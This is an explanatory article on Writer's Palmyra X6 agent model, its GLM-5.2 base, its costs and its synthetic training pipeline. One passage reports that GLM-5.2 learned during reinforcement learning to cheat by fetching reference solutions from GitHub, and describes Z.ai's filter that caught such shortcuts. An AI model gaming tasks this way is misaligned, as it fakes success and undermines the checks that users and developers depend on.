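# Palmyra X6, Writer's flagship model of August 2026

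## What Writer released in August 2026

Palmyra X6 is a large language model that the San Francisco company Writer announced on 13 August 2026. Writer intends it mainly for agents, systems in which a model plans a piece of work, looks things up, operates other software and continues over many steps. Writer built X6 by taking GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had published for anyone to download, and training it further on examples of agents at work. Alongside the model, Writer released a rebuilt version of the software that runs its agents and new tools that let customers see and limit what those agents spend.

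Writer sells to large companies, mainly to their marketing, sales and other business teams. Its founders, chief executive May Habib and chief technology officer Waseem AlShikh, have worked together since 2013, when they started a translation company called Qordoba. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, Qordoba raised $23 million and won clients such as LinkedIn and HSBC before the pair turned it into Writer in 2020. They reasoned that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could rewrite off-brand text in a company's own style, just as it could translate French into English. Corporate buyers were wary of the idea until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Contrary Research puts Writer's annual recurring revenue at $2 million in 2022 and more than $47 million in 2024. Investors valued the company at $1.9 billion in November 2024, according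 to VentureBeat's *Writer releases Palmyra X5*, which lists Accenture, Marriott, Uber and Vanguard as Writer customers.

### An agent at work

A marketing manager at a bank might ask an agent to draft a campaign for a new savings account, using the product sheet, the brand guidelines and the results of last year's campaign. For the agent to do this, the model, the documents and the software connecting them have to work together.

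The model takes in text and produces text. Providers measure both in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and charge per million tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. A window of one million tokens holds roughly 1,500 pages, so the bank's three documents would fit easily.

The model needs the harness, the software around it, to open the product sheet. The harness sends the model the manager's request, a system message (standing instructions, for instance about tone and what the agent may not do) and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as a search of the document library for "savings account fees". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. Each call to the model is one turn. A campaign might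 take a dozen turns to find and read the documents, outline and draft the emails, compare the drafts with the brand guidelines, and revise them. The full record of the attempt, with its reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer, is called a trajectory.

The agent can also give part of the job to a sub-agent, a second agent that works through last year's results in its own context and returns a summary. The first agent then keeps half a page of findings in its context for the remaining turns, instead of forty pages of spreadsheets.

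All this uses far more tokens than a chat, because the model keeps nothing between one call and the next. A simple harness therefore resends the whole history every time. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, Writer's paper on its agent software, write the cost of this habit as a formula. Leaving aside documents that the harness fetches for a single turn, a task of *k* turns, with *S* tokens of standing material and *m* tokens added at each turn, needs a total input of about

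*kS* + *m* × *k*(*k* − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. Suppose the bank's system message, tool list and request total 3,000 tokens, and each turn adds 1,000 more, half written by the model and half returned by a tool. The input totals 102,000 tokens over 12 turns, although the last call contains only 14,000. Over 24 turns it totals 348,000, so doubling the number of turns more than triples the input. Someone who asks a chatbot for a launch email pays for only one call.

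These numbers are invented for illustration, but measured ones show the same pattern. Ali and colleagues cite Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which found that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. Sub-agents can reduce how much the main agent holds in its context and still raise the total number of tokens, since each one needs its own instructions and makes its own calls.

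A provider may offer prompt caching, which discounts input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request. How much a customer saves depends on what the harness puts at the beginning of each request and whether that part stays the same from turn to turn.

The manager can judge a single campaign by reading it. A developer comparing several models on many tasks usually uses an LLM judge, a language model that receives the task, the answer and a set of criteria, and returns a score. Writer uses LLM judges both to select training examples and to score finished work, so much of the evidence about X6 consists of one model's scores for another's output.

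### The announcement

Habib promoted the release on its lower cost. "The enterprise is absolutely sick of chasing the next benchmark," she said in The Next Web's *Writer bets on cheaper AI agents with Palmyra X6*. According to Writer, the large AI labs have little reason to help customers use fewer tokens, because they earn more with every token used.

The rebuilt harness is the part of the release aimed most directly at that complaint. Writer says the harness now answers simple questions directly, draws up a structured plan only for complex work, and can run high-volume jobs in batches or pass them to sub-agents. It does not require Palmyra X6. Administrators can offer their teams models from Anthropic or OpenAI, or connect models the company already rents through Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock or Nvidia's NIM service. The spending tools add usage reports, alerts and limits. They also cover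 Playbooks and Skills, the repeatable workflows and packaged instructions that employees build and share.

Some of this was already available to customers by 13 August. In its product changelog, Writer (2026) lists the pages for analytics and consumption data under 13 July, and X6 and the controls on teams' model access under 6 August.

The announcement's main claims are these:

| Subject | Writer's claim |
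|---|---|
| Cost | 52% lower on average for Writer Agent, the company's main agent product, when it runs on X6 |
| Speed | 48% improvement, same pairing |
| Quality | 10% improvement, same pairing |
| Capability | Average score of 0.87 out of 1.00 across nine of Writer's own evaluations |
| Endurance | Up to eight hours of unattended work toward a single goal |
| Political bias | Least biased of the models that Writer evaluated |

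The first three figures come from Writer's test of its old and new agent software on six models. According to the announcement, the new software reduced cost per task by an average of 41% and completion time by 44% across all six, with quality unchanged. The 52% figure applies only to X6 with the new software, while the 41% figure is the average across models.

Palmyra X6's score of 0.87 comes from evaluations that Writer modelled on its customers' workflows, which cover tasks such as finding facts in company documents, using tools, delegating to sub-agents and keeping to a brand's voice. Writer gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.86, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.85, GPT-5.5 0.80 and Gemini 3.1 0.77. The prices it lists differ far more, at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens for X6, against $15 and $75 for Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 price needs checking, because SiliconANGLE's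 *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026), published the same day as Writer's release, lists it as $3 and $15, a fifth of Writer's figures.

### Palmyra X5

Writer released its previous flagship, Palmyra X5, on 28 April 2025. X5's selling points were a context window of one million tokens, eight times that of its predecessor X4, and a low price of $0.60 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Writer (2025) promised that all its future language models would have a window of at least a million tokens. It also said that it had trained X5 "with synthetic data for just $1 million in GPUs". Synthetic data is model-generated text, and GPUs are the chips on which developers train models.

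Writer gave a fuller account of X5 in December 2025, when it answered a questionnaire for the transparency index of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which grades developers on how much they disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company describes X5 as a closed model with 456 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It says the main training stage used 4 trillion tokens of text. The data included public internet text, licensed material and synthetic text, a broader mix than the launch announcement suggested. It puts the cost of building the model at $7 million to $8 million, including $6 million for computing.

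The two cost figures may both be right. Writer said the final training run took about four weeks on 512 GPUs, or 340,000 GPU-hours. At $1 million, that is just under $3 per GPU-hour, a believable rental price. The announcement's figure may therefore cover only the final run and exclude the experiments that led up to it, though Writer did not explain the difference.

The reported amount of computation is harder to reconcile with the hardware figures. Writer put the final run at 1.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Over 340,000 GPU-hours, that averages about 980 trillion operations a second per chip, almost exactly the peak rating of an Nvidia H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. Real training runs usually reach less than half of the peak. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak, could account for the figure, but Writer did not say it had used it. Writer also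 described the chips in one answer as all H100s and in another as a mix of H100s and the slower A100s. The disclosure is therefore more useful as a guide to the project's general scale than as a set of exact measurements.

In its developer documentation, Writer gives 14 December 2026 as the deprecation date for X4 and X5 and tells customers to move to X6, which has a context window of one million tokens and is the default model for Writer Agent. Writer told Stanford that it continues to support a deprecated model for some time and announces the end of support at least six months ahead. AWS's *Palmyra X5* page lists 21 March 2027 as the model's end-of-life date on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. As of early December 2026, no announcement appears to have changed X6's status.

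Moving from X5 to X6 costs customers more per token. Without any caching discount, the bank's twelve-turn campaign would cost about 10 cents at X5's launch prices and about 25 cents on X6. To break even, X6 would have to finish the job with about 40% as many tokens as X5. The announcement's claim of a 52% saving therefore does not mean that X6 is cheaper to run than X5. A customer who follows Writer's advice can save money only if X6 does the work with fewer tokens or better caching.

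### From a full training run to post-training

Writer told Stanford that X5 "is not dependent on or derived from any model", presenting it as Writer's own work at every stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns language and general knowledge from trillions of tokens, which takes most of the computing. Post-training then changes how the model behaves or adds skills. Companies used to have to do both to build a strong model of their own.

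For X6, Writer did only the post-training. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers once often carried out the whole training sequence, but that post-training an existing high-performing model is now often enough, provided that the data is good and the training method suits the purpose. Open-weight models make this possible, because anyone can download their parameters and then run or alter them, even where the developer keeps the original training data private. X6's base model, GLM-5.2, is an open-weight model.

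Du and colleagues used 64 GPUs and what they describe as a relatively small set of trajectories for the final training of X6, compared with the 512 GPUs and trillions of tokens Writer reported for X5. They used anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), which trains a model on examples while penalising it for moving away from the base model.

Most of X6's knowledge comes from Z.ai's training of its base model, GLM-5.2, and Du and colleagues accept that X6 largely inherits its behaviour outside agent work. For a buyer, a high score for X6 is therefore weak evidence of what Writer contributed unless GLM-5.2 has been run on the same test. Du and colleagues' statement that all the training data was generated and stored in the United States, on American hardware, applies only to Writer's training, not to the earlier pretraining. Writer licenses X6 commercially, but a competitor, or a customer with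 enough engineers, can download the same base model and build on it.

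## The base model, GLM-5.2

To replace Palmyra X5, Writer adapted the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead of training another model from scratch or reselling a closed one from a company such as Anthropic. That choice determined most of what X6 can do and how much hardware it needs. It also raised questions about China that X5 had not.

### Build, resell or adapt

Training from scratch gives a company the most control, because it selects the data and the design and depends on nobody's licence. Matching the best open-weight models this way would have strained Writer's budget. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter that the model uses on that token. In its repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai lists 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens of pretraining data for GLM-5, the model from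 which it developed GLM-5.2. Pretraining therefore took roughly

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

almost six times the figure Writer gave for X5. H100 chips running at 40% of their peak would need about 4.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost some $14 million at $3 an hour. That pays for one successful run. Writer put the whole cost of X5 at seven or eight times the $1 million it had advertised for GPUs, and the same ratio would bring a model of GLM-5's size to around $100 million, about twice Writer's annual recurring revenue in 2024. These numbers are rough, but the project would still look expensive at half the price.

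A company that resells a closed model needs no training budget and can offer more capability, but the supplier keeps the weights and sets the price. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, by the developer Simon Willison (2026), lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 and $25. The Opus prices differ from both Writer's figures and SiliconANGLE's. A company paying the prices Willison lists would lose money selling tokens at X6's $2 and $8.

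Access to a closed model can also end suddenly. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens one day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5.

Writer adapted an open-weight model, so it paid only for the last stage of training and kept its own copy of the weights, which no supplier can switch off. However, it had no control over the pretraining data or the base model's design. Du and colleagues also trained X6 with slime, an open-source program from Z.ai's GLM team, and copied part of their optimiser's design from Z.ai's published recipe.

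Du and colleagues write that they chose GLM-5.2 "after extensive testing", but do not name the models they rejected or publish the test results. They had developed their training method on a less advanced model and switched to GLM-5.2 for the final run. Writer's changelog lists X6 under 6 August, 51 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights.

### How GLM-5.2 works

GLM-5.2 passes text through 78 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. For example, when the bank's agent writes the savings account's monthly fee into an email, attention brings in information from the right line of the product sheet. Writer changed the parameter values but not this design, so X6 has the same design.

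Each of the first three layers has a single feed-forward network that processes every token. The other 75 layers use a mixture of experts. Each has 256 smaller networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for every token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Each also has one more expert that processes every token. The division of labour among the experts develops during training, without anyone assigning them subjects such as law or cooking.

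The sizes in Du and colleagues' report show how much computation this saves. An expert of the usual design has three matrices of 6,144 by 2,048 numbers, or about 38 million parameters. With 257 experts in each of 75 layers, the experts account for about 728 billion of the model's 744 billion parameters. Each token uses only nine experts per layer, or about 25 billion parameters, and attention and the other shared parts bring the total to about 40 billion. Each token therefore needs about a nineteenth of the computation it would need if it used all the parameters.

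The design does not save memory in the same way, since the next token may need any of the experts. Willison puts the weights at 1.51 terabytes, more than the 1.13 terabytes of memory in a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Writer also makes a version of X6 that stores its parameters in four bits instead of 16, which should shrink the weights to roughly 0.4 terabytes.

Long documents take up memory too. For every token so far, the server stores keys, which the model uses to find relevant tokens, and values, which hold the information it retrieves from them. GLM-5.2 has 64 attention heads, which search the text in parallel. Storing a key and a value of 256 numbers each for every head would take about 33,000 numbers per token in each layer. GLM-5.2 instead uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses these to 512 numbers and adds 64 for the token's position. Over 78 layers and a million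 tokens, at two bytes per number, this reduces the memory needed from about 5 terabytes to 90 gigabytes.

Even with compression, attention would still compare each new token with every earlier one. GLM-5.2 avoids this with an indexer, a small network that scores all the earlier positions and selects the 2,048 that look most relevant. Full attention then works only on those, about 0.2% of a million-token context. If the indexer does not select a relevant line, such as one stating a monthly fee, attention in that layer cannot retrieve it.

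Rating a million positions in every layer itself takes a lot of computation, so Z.ai runs the indexer in one layer and reuses its selection in the next three. Z.ai calls this IndexShare and reports that it cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of a million tokens. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka cites an earlier study in which neighbouring layers' selections overlapped by 70% to 100%, which suggests that most of the skipped work was repetition. However, the three layers that reuse a selection cannot select new positions, even when their own processing has made another passage relevant. Z.ai introduced the sharing during training, on sequences of 128,000 tokens, so that the remaining indexers could adapt to it.

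IndexShare also limits which software can run the model. Du and colleagues specify version 0.5.13.post1 or later of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, or an equivalent that explicitly supports IndexShare. Customers who use X6 through Writer's service will not notice this requirement, but a bank that runs models on its own servers may first need its security department to approve a newer version of SGLang.

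### Release and standing in June 2026

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June 2026 and published the weights under the MIT licence on 16 June. The licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice, so Writer owes Z.ai no fee and can sell X6 on its own commercial terms.

GLM-5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, up from 200,000 in GLM-5.1, so Writer could use it and still keep its promise of at least a million tokens in every future model. GLM-5.2 accepts only text. Writer kept that design, so X6 cannot process a campaign's photographs unless another model describes them first.

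Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) placed it first among open-weight models on the testing company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55. The leading open-weight models compared as follows:

| Model | Index score | GDPval-AA v2 | Output tokens per index task | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
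| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 1524 | 43,000 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 1328 | 37,000 | $0.05 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 | 1418 | 24,000 | $0.18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | – | 35,000 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 | – | 26,000 | $0.25 |

Of the benchmarks listed, GDPval-AA is the closest to Writer's business. It tests agents on realistic professional tasks, and a panel of LLM judges rates the results. The scores use the Elo system from chess, with human performance set at 1000. GLM-5.2 scored 1524, and on the usual Elo scale a 524-point lead means winning about 95% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 scored about the same, at 1514. The scores reflect the judges' preferences, and a customer's own staff may have different standards.

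The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2, finishing its assessment on 8 July. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That puts it about six months behind the American closed models. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, found almost the same gap from using it. He judged it the first open-weight model that felt right as a general agent in coding software, a threshold he associates with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 204 days before GLM-5.2.

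GLM-5.2's heavy token use is awkward for Writer, which sells Palmyra X6 as economical. GLM-5.2 wrote 65% more output per task than GLM-5.1, and its cost per task rose by 84% even though Z.ai kept its prices in line with the earlier model's. At Z.ai's price of $4.40 per million output tokens, the 43,000 tokens it wrote per task cost about 19 cents, so most of the 46-cent total must have come from input. Artificial Analysis still found no cheaper model at the same level of intelligence. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored seven points lower but cost about a ninth as much per task, which may make it a better choice for routine work.

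Writer has some room to reduce these numbers. Artificial Analysis ran GLM-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, and 37,000 of the 43,000 output tokens were reasoning. Z.ai also provides a lower setting and an option to turn reasoning off, though either may reduce quality. It is less clear that Writer's training method, ASFT, helps, because it keeps X6 close to GLM-5.2 and so tends to preserve its behavior, including its long reasoning. Du and colleagues do not report how many tokens X6 and GLM-5.2 use on the same tasks, so their report does not show whether post-training reduced token use.

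### What the Chinese origin implies

A model's weights are files of numbers and cannot send a customer's documents anywhere. The documents go where the harness and the server's operator send them. A company that calls Z.ai's own service sends its prompts to Z.ai. If it uses GLM-5.2 through an outside host such as Fireworks or Baseten, or X6 through Writer, it sends them to that provider instead.

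Writer responds to concerns about origin by saying that it did its own training in the United States. That answer doesn't cover where the machines that run X6 for customers are located, so a buyer who cares about location may want to ask Writer to specify this in the contract.

Moving the weights to an American server does not change how the model behaves. An agent can search, run code and send messages, so a model with harmful tendencies could do damage wherever it is hosted. Du and colleagues recommend the usual precautions for agents: a list of permitted tools for each task, an isolated environment for running code, and human approval for consequential actions.

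During Z.ai's reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, GLM-5.2 learned to cheat more often than GLM-5.1 had, for instance by fetching a reference solution from the code-sharing site GitHub. Z.ai added a filter that flagged suspicious tool calls. A separate language model judged each flagged call, and the system returned dummy data when the call was a shortcut. Buyers should test whether X6 still cheats in this way, and should also test the political and safety behaviour it inherits from GLM-5.2.

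Z.ai is subject to US export restrictions under its former name, Zhipu AI. The US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to its Entity List on 16 January 2025, saying that their AI research advances China's military modernisation (Federal Register, 2025). Anyone who wants to send these companies goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the department refuses by default.

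The rule controls what goes to Zhipu, and does not forbid Americans to download weights that Zhipu has published or to sell a model built from them. NVIDIA offers GLM-5.2 in its software catalogue, marked as ready for commercial use and worldwide deployment, which shows how one large American exporter interprets its obligations. The rule could apply to Writer if it shared unpublished technology, such as engineering data from X6, with Z.ai. The government amends the list, so a buyer's lawyers should check the current entry. A buyer that works for a government agency should also check its contracts, because a procurement clause can exclude software of Chinese origin that export law allows, and may also cover a model derived from GLM-5.2.

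The listing can also deter buyers it does not bind. In *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), MLex expected the listing to affect business confidence and linked it to Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government. Zhipu rejected the decision as having no factual basis and expected little effect on its business (Zhang, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, 2025).

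In an article on longform.social, the consultant Pareekh Jain said Western companies would want independent tests, successful deployments at other large companies, strong security controls and long-term support before adopting GLM-5.2. Writer can provide the security controls and support, and its customer list may help with the deployments. It can't provide independent tests itself, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 before X6 existed.

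### GLM-5.3 and the moving base

On Friday 14 August, the day after Writer announced X6, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, as Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reported. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model uses the same pretrained network as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training. Z.ai's release notes, *New Released* (2026), give the date as 18 August. That may be when developers gained access, since Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reported that only coding-plan subscribers had it at launch.

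GLM-5.3 made large gains over GLM-5.2 in the kind of work Writer had trained X6 to do. According to the card, its score rose from 26.2 to 48.2 on AutomationBench and from 59.9 to 73.0 on Toolathlon Verified, another test of agents. On GDPval-AA v2, which Artificial Analysis ran, GLM-5.3 scored 1769 and GLM-5.2 scored 1508. Claude Opus 4.8, which Writer placed just below X6 in its announcement, scored 1588.

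Writer and Z.ai both improved GLM-5.2 through post-training. Writer deliberately kept its effort small, while Z.ai attributes its improvements to more training environments, more varied tasks and more computing. Du and colleagues dated their report 12 August, so their comparisons don't include GLM-5.3, which is worth considering for customers choosing a model now.

The new model also came with delays and licence terms that GLM-5.2 did not have. Z.ai held back the weights for safety testing because GLM-5.3 had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published them on 25 August under its own licence. This follows the MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze. A company that sells access to the model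 as a service, and whose group takes in more than $10 billion over any twelve months, must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

Writer is far too small for the condition to apply, and the licence exempts finished products that embed the model in particular features. But Amazon is large enough, and it might need Z.ai's approval before selling a successor built on GLM-5.3 through Amazon Bedrock, where Writer sells X5. GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai's release notes list under 26 August, avoids this problem because it has the plain MIT licence. It also accepts images and uses 18 billion active parameters, compared with GLM-5.2's 40 billion, so it could suit Writer's marketing customers better than the larger model.

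Writer does not have to follow Z.ai's releases and can keep selling X6 under GLM-5.2's licence. It could also repeat its post-training on GLM-5.3, much as it changed models while developing X6, but it would then have to repeat its safety tests too. Z.ai's additional training had raised the score from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which measures how far an agent gets in exploiting software flaws.

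## How the training examples were made

Language models wrote every plan, tool call and answer in the trajectories that Writer used to train X6. Du and colleagues took the tasks from Writer's own subject experts and from outside suites. Some of these suites were benchmarks, so test material could have leaked into the training data.

### From a task to a training example

Suppose the task is to find out how and why the operating margin of Harrow Foods, an invented company, changed between 2023 and 2024. Operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue.

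A first model, the teacher, solves the task. It searches for the company's annual reports and opens both. It finds an operating profit of $480 million on revenue of $4 billion for 2023, and $420 million on $4.2 billion for 2024. It works out the two margins with a calculator tool, then answers that the margin fell from 12% to 10% and that management blamed the fall on the price of cocoa.

Writer first uses software to reduce this trajectory to a strategy, rather than training X6 on the trajectory itself. The software removes the final answer, replaces the numbers and dates in the teacher's reasoning with placeholders, and masks the arguments of the tool calls, such as the search terms. The remaining outline might be "find the annual reports for both years, divide operating profit by revenue in each, compare the results and look for management's explanation." The names of the tools follow,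 in the order the teacher used them.

A second model, the student, receives the task with this strategy in its system message. It is told to treat the strategy only as guidance and to get every value from its own tool calls. It must call a tool in its first turn. The student therefore has to choose its own search terms, find the reports on the live web and work out the margins again. Trajectories that pass Writer's checks become training examples.

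### Why the student repeats the work

The teacher had already solved the task, and the purpose of the second attempt is to get the solution in the student's own wording.

Training on an example raises the probability of the tokens in it. An example written by another model contains many tokens that the model being trained would seldom have chosen, and making them likely takes larger changes to its parameters. These changes can weaken other skills that depend on the same parameters, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

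Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured this on a small Llama 2 chat model. After ordinary training on examples of function calls, its score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 13.4 to 9.8. When the model instead trained on reference answers it had rewritten in its own words, its coding score rose to 15.2 and it learned function calls slightly better. Ordinary training on school maths problems also cut the share of jailbreak attempts that the model handled safely from 89% to 55%, and rewriting the answers brought it back only to 66%.

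Writer cites *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer method also called self-distillation fine-tuning. The method uses two copies of one model. The first copy gets only the task and writes an attempt. The second gets the task and an expert's solution, and training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's at every token of the attempt. Training therefore corrects the model in situations its own mistakes lead to, which an expert's solution might never reach.

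The method works only if a model can make good use of a solution without drifting far from its usual behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, which chose the right tool call in 42% of cases on its own and in 100% when shown a solution. They also measured how far its probabilities moved from the original model's, on a scale where zero means no change. Showing the model a solution moved them by 0.68, while ordinary training on the experts' solutions moved them by 1.26.

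Writer still showed the model a solution but dropped the token-by-token correction. The student is given the strategy and writes the whole trajectory, which Writer saves for later training. This is simpler and takes less compute. Writer could check each trajectory once and reuse it across its development runs, while the original method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. The drawback is that X6 never trained on attempts it had made without help. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, training on saved outputs from the copy that was given the solution. It beat ordinary fine-tuning but consistently did worse than the full method.

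*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some loss of earlier skills. It models reasoning as a route through a network of steps, with hints only for the difficult ones. Under fairly strong assumptions, it proves that self-distillation on a model's own attempts changes the model's behaviour only at the steps the hints cover. Ordinary fine-tuning changes behaviour at every step of an example and can overwrite earlier skills. Writer trained on complete saved trajectories, so the proof doesn't cover its method, which relies more on the penalty in ASFT to preserve old skills.

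It is also unclear whether the examples were in X6's own words. Du and colleagues kept the same data when they replaced their development model with GLM-5.2, and they do not name the student model. If the earlier model wrote the trajectories, GLM-5.2 learned from another model's text. The mismatch might be small if the two models were closely related, but no one can judge that unless Writer names the student.

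### The limits and checks

Each task allows up to six attempts. The software abandons an attempt as soon as it breaks one of the effort limits, before spending money on a judge. Trajectories that survive go through several more checks:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effort limits: 30 turns, 20 tool calls, 4 calls in a row to one tool, 3 calls that return errors, 3 identical calls | Loops and wasteful searching | A short, tidy route to a wrong answer |
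| LLM judge: three judgements, majority vote, pass at 0.5 | Refusals and answers that differ from the teacher's | A teacher's mistake that the student repeats |
| Copying filter: no mention of the strategy, no answer without tool calls, four-word overlap with the teacher's reasoning of at most 0.8 | Answers taken from the strategy instead of the tools | Copying in other words, after a few token searches |
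| Format rules: at most 50 messages, some tool use, a final answer | Unfinished or overlong records | Any error of substance |
| Panel of two LLMs: keep, rewrite or remove | Poor work that got past the earlier checks | Errors that both models overlook |

The limit of 20 tool calls is stricter than the limit of 30 turns. An agent normally calls at least one tool in every turn except the last, so most attempts would reach the call limit by turn 21.

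The judge reads the whole trajectory, including the reasoning, and compares the result with the teacher's answer. It gives 1.0 for correct, high-quality work, 0.5 for correct, low-quality work, and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal. A pass mark of 0.5 therefore lets in low-quality work as long as it is correct.

A mistake by the teacher is more serious. Suppose the teacher had used Harrow's adjusted operating profit for 2024, which leaves out restructuring costs, and reported a margin of 11% instead of 10%. The strategy would probably still mention adjusted profit, because the software masks numbers but keeps the outline of the reasoning. A student that followed it would also arrive at 11% and pass, while one that used the correct figure would fail and have to try again, so the retries would favour the mistake. Du and colleagues say they start from successful teacher trajectories, but do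 not explain how they decide which trajectories were successful.

Retries also weaken the majority vote. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of bad trajectories and its errors are independent, a majority of three judgements reduces the rate to 2.8%. But a student that fails all six attempts has about a 16% chance of at least one false pass. The real figure could be higher, because the same model makes all three judgements and may repeat its errors.

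The two-model panel gives some protection because it scores each trajectory independently. But its option to rewrite could undo part of the pipeline's purpose, since an example rewritten by a model other than the student is no longer entirely in the student's words.

None of these checks detects a subtler fault that Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found in correct answers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 correct answers that it had written with the full solution in view, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 54.8 to 20.2. After training on 800 correct answers that it had written without help, it scored 51.0. With the solution in view, the model had written short, confident answers and seldom questioned a step. Training taught it to answer the same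 way when it had no solution to consult, and that approach does not work there.

Writer's masking may reduce this risk. When Kim and colleagues removed the detailed reasoning from the solution and left only the final write-up, the model expressed doubt almost as often as it did without help. Writer's strategies instead keep an outline of the reasoning and hide the answer, so it is hard to say how much they suppress doubt. An agent can also check its work with tools, which a model solving a maths problem alone cannot do. Comparing how often X6 and GLM-5.2 notice and correct their own mistakes would be a useful test.

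### What the examples cover

The final mix combined 12 private datasets in six categories:

| Category | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Financial research with web search | 1 |
| Data analysis and coding, sometimes with web search | 2 |
| Clinical and medical agent tasks | 1 |
| Collections of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software | 2 |
| Long tasks with many tools in simulated worlds | 5 |
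| Answering questions from document collections | 1 |

The categories do not include marketing, one of Writer's main markets. X6's training with tools and documents may help an agent draft a bank's campaign, but the agent's writing ability probably comes more from GLM-5.2 than from that training.

Du and colleagues describe the final set only as relatively small, but their experiments suggest that it has hundreds of trajectories. A stricter version of the panel that they tried kept 37% of trajectories, and they list a subset of 240 produced by this pruning. Those figures would imply a pool of about 650, though the subset may have come from an earlier mix. Another 12-dataset mix that they tried had about 608 trajectories.

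If the set had 650 trajectories, each dataset would contribute about 54 on average. Writer trained on sequences of up to 65,536 tokens, so the whole set would contain at most 43 million tokens, a tiny fraction of GLM-5's pretraining data.

### Whether a few hundred examples are enough

Du and colleagues cite two papers to support using such a small set. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 mathematics problems from tens of millions and trained a model on careful solutions to them. It scored 57.1% on AIME, while an earlier model trained on about a hundred times as many examples scored 6.5%. Ye and colleagues argue that a few examples are enough when the model has already learned the knowledge in pretraining, because the examples only have to show it how to use that knowledge. GLM-5.2 was a strong candidate for this approach because it was a leading open-weight model.

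*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents by training GLM-4.5, an earlier model from Z.ai, on 78 trajectories that GPT-5 had produced while working with four PhD students. This raised the model's score on AgencyBench from 45.1 to 73.5, while training on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised it only to 47.8.

The gain was much smaller on tasks less like the training data. AgencyBench's ten tasks are in the same two fields as the 78 training examples, and the model worked in the same command-line software that had produced those examples. On seven other benchmarks, the average of the scores that Xiao and colleagues list rose from 42.1 before training to 45.6 after it. Without the command-line software, it rose from 48.7 to 49.7. The model kept its coding skills even though GPT-5 had written the examples, so text from another model is evidently not always harmful,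 at least in such small amounts.

The closest precedent for Writer's approach is *daVinci-Agency* (2026), which trained GLM-4.6 on 239 trajectories that the model had generated itself. These trajectories followed chains of related changes to real software projects. The model's average score across six benchmarks rose from 0.441 to 0.475, and its score on Toolathlon rose from 0.157 to 0.231.

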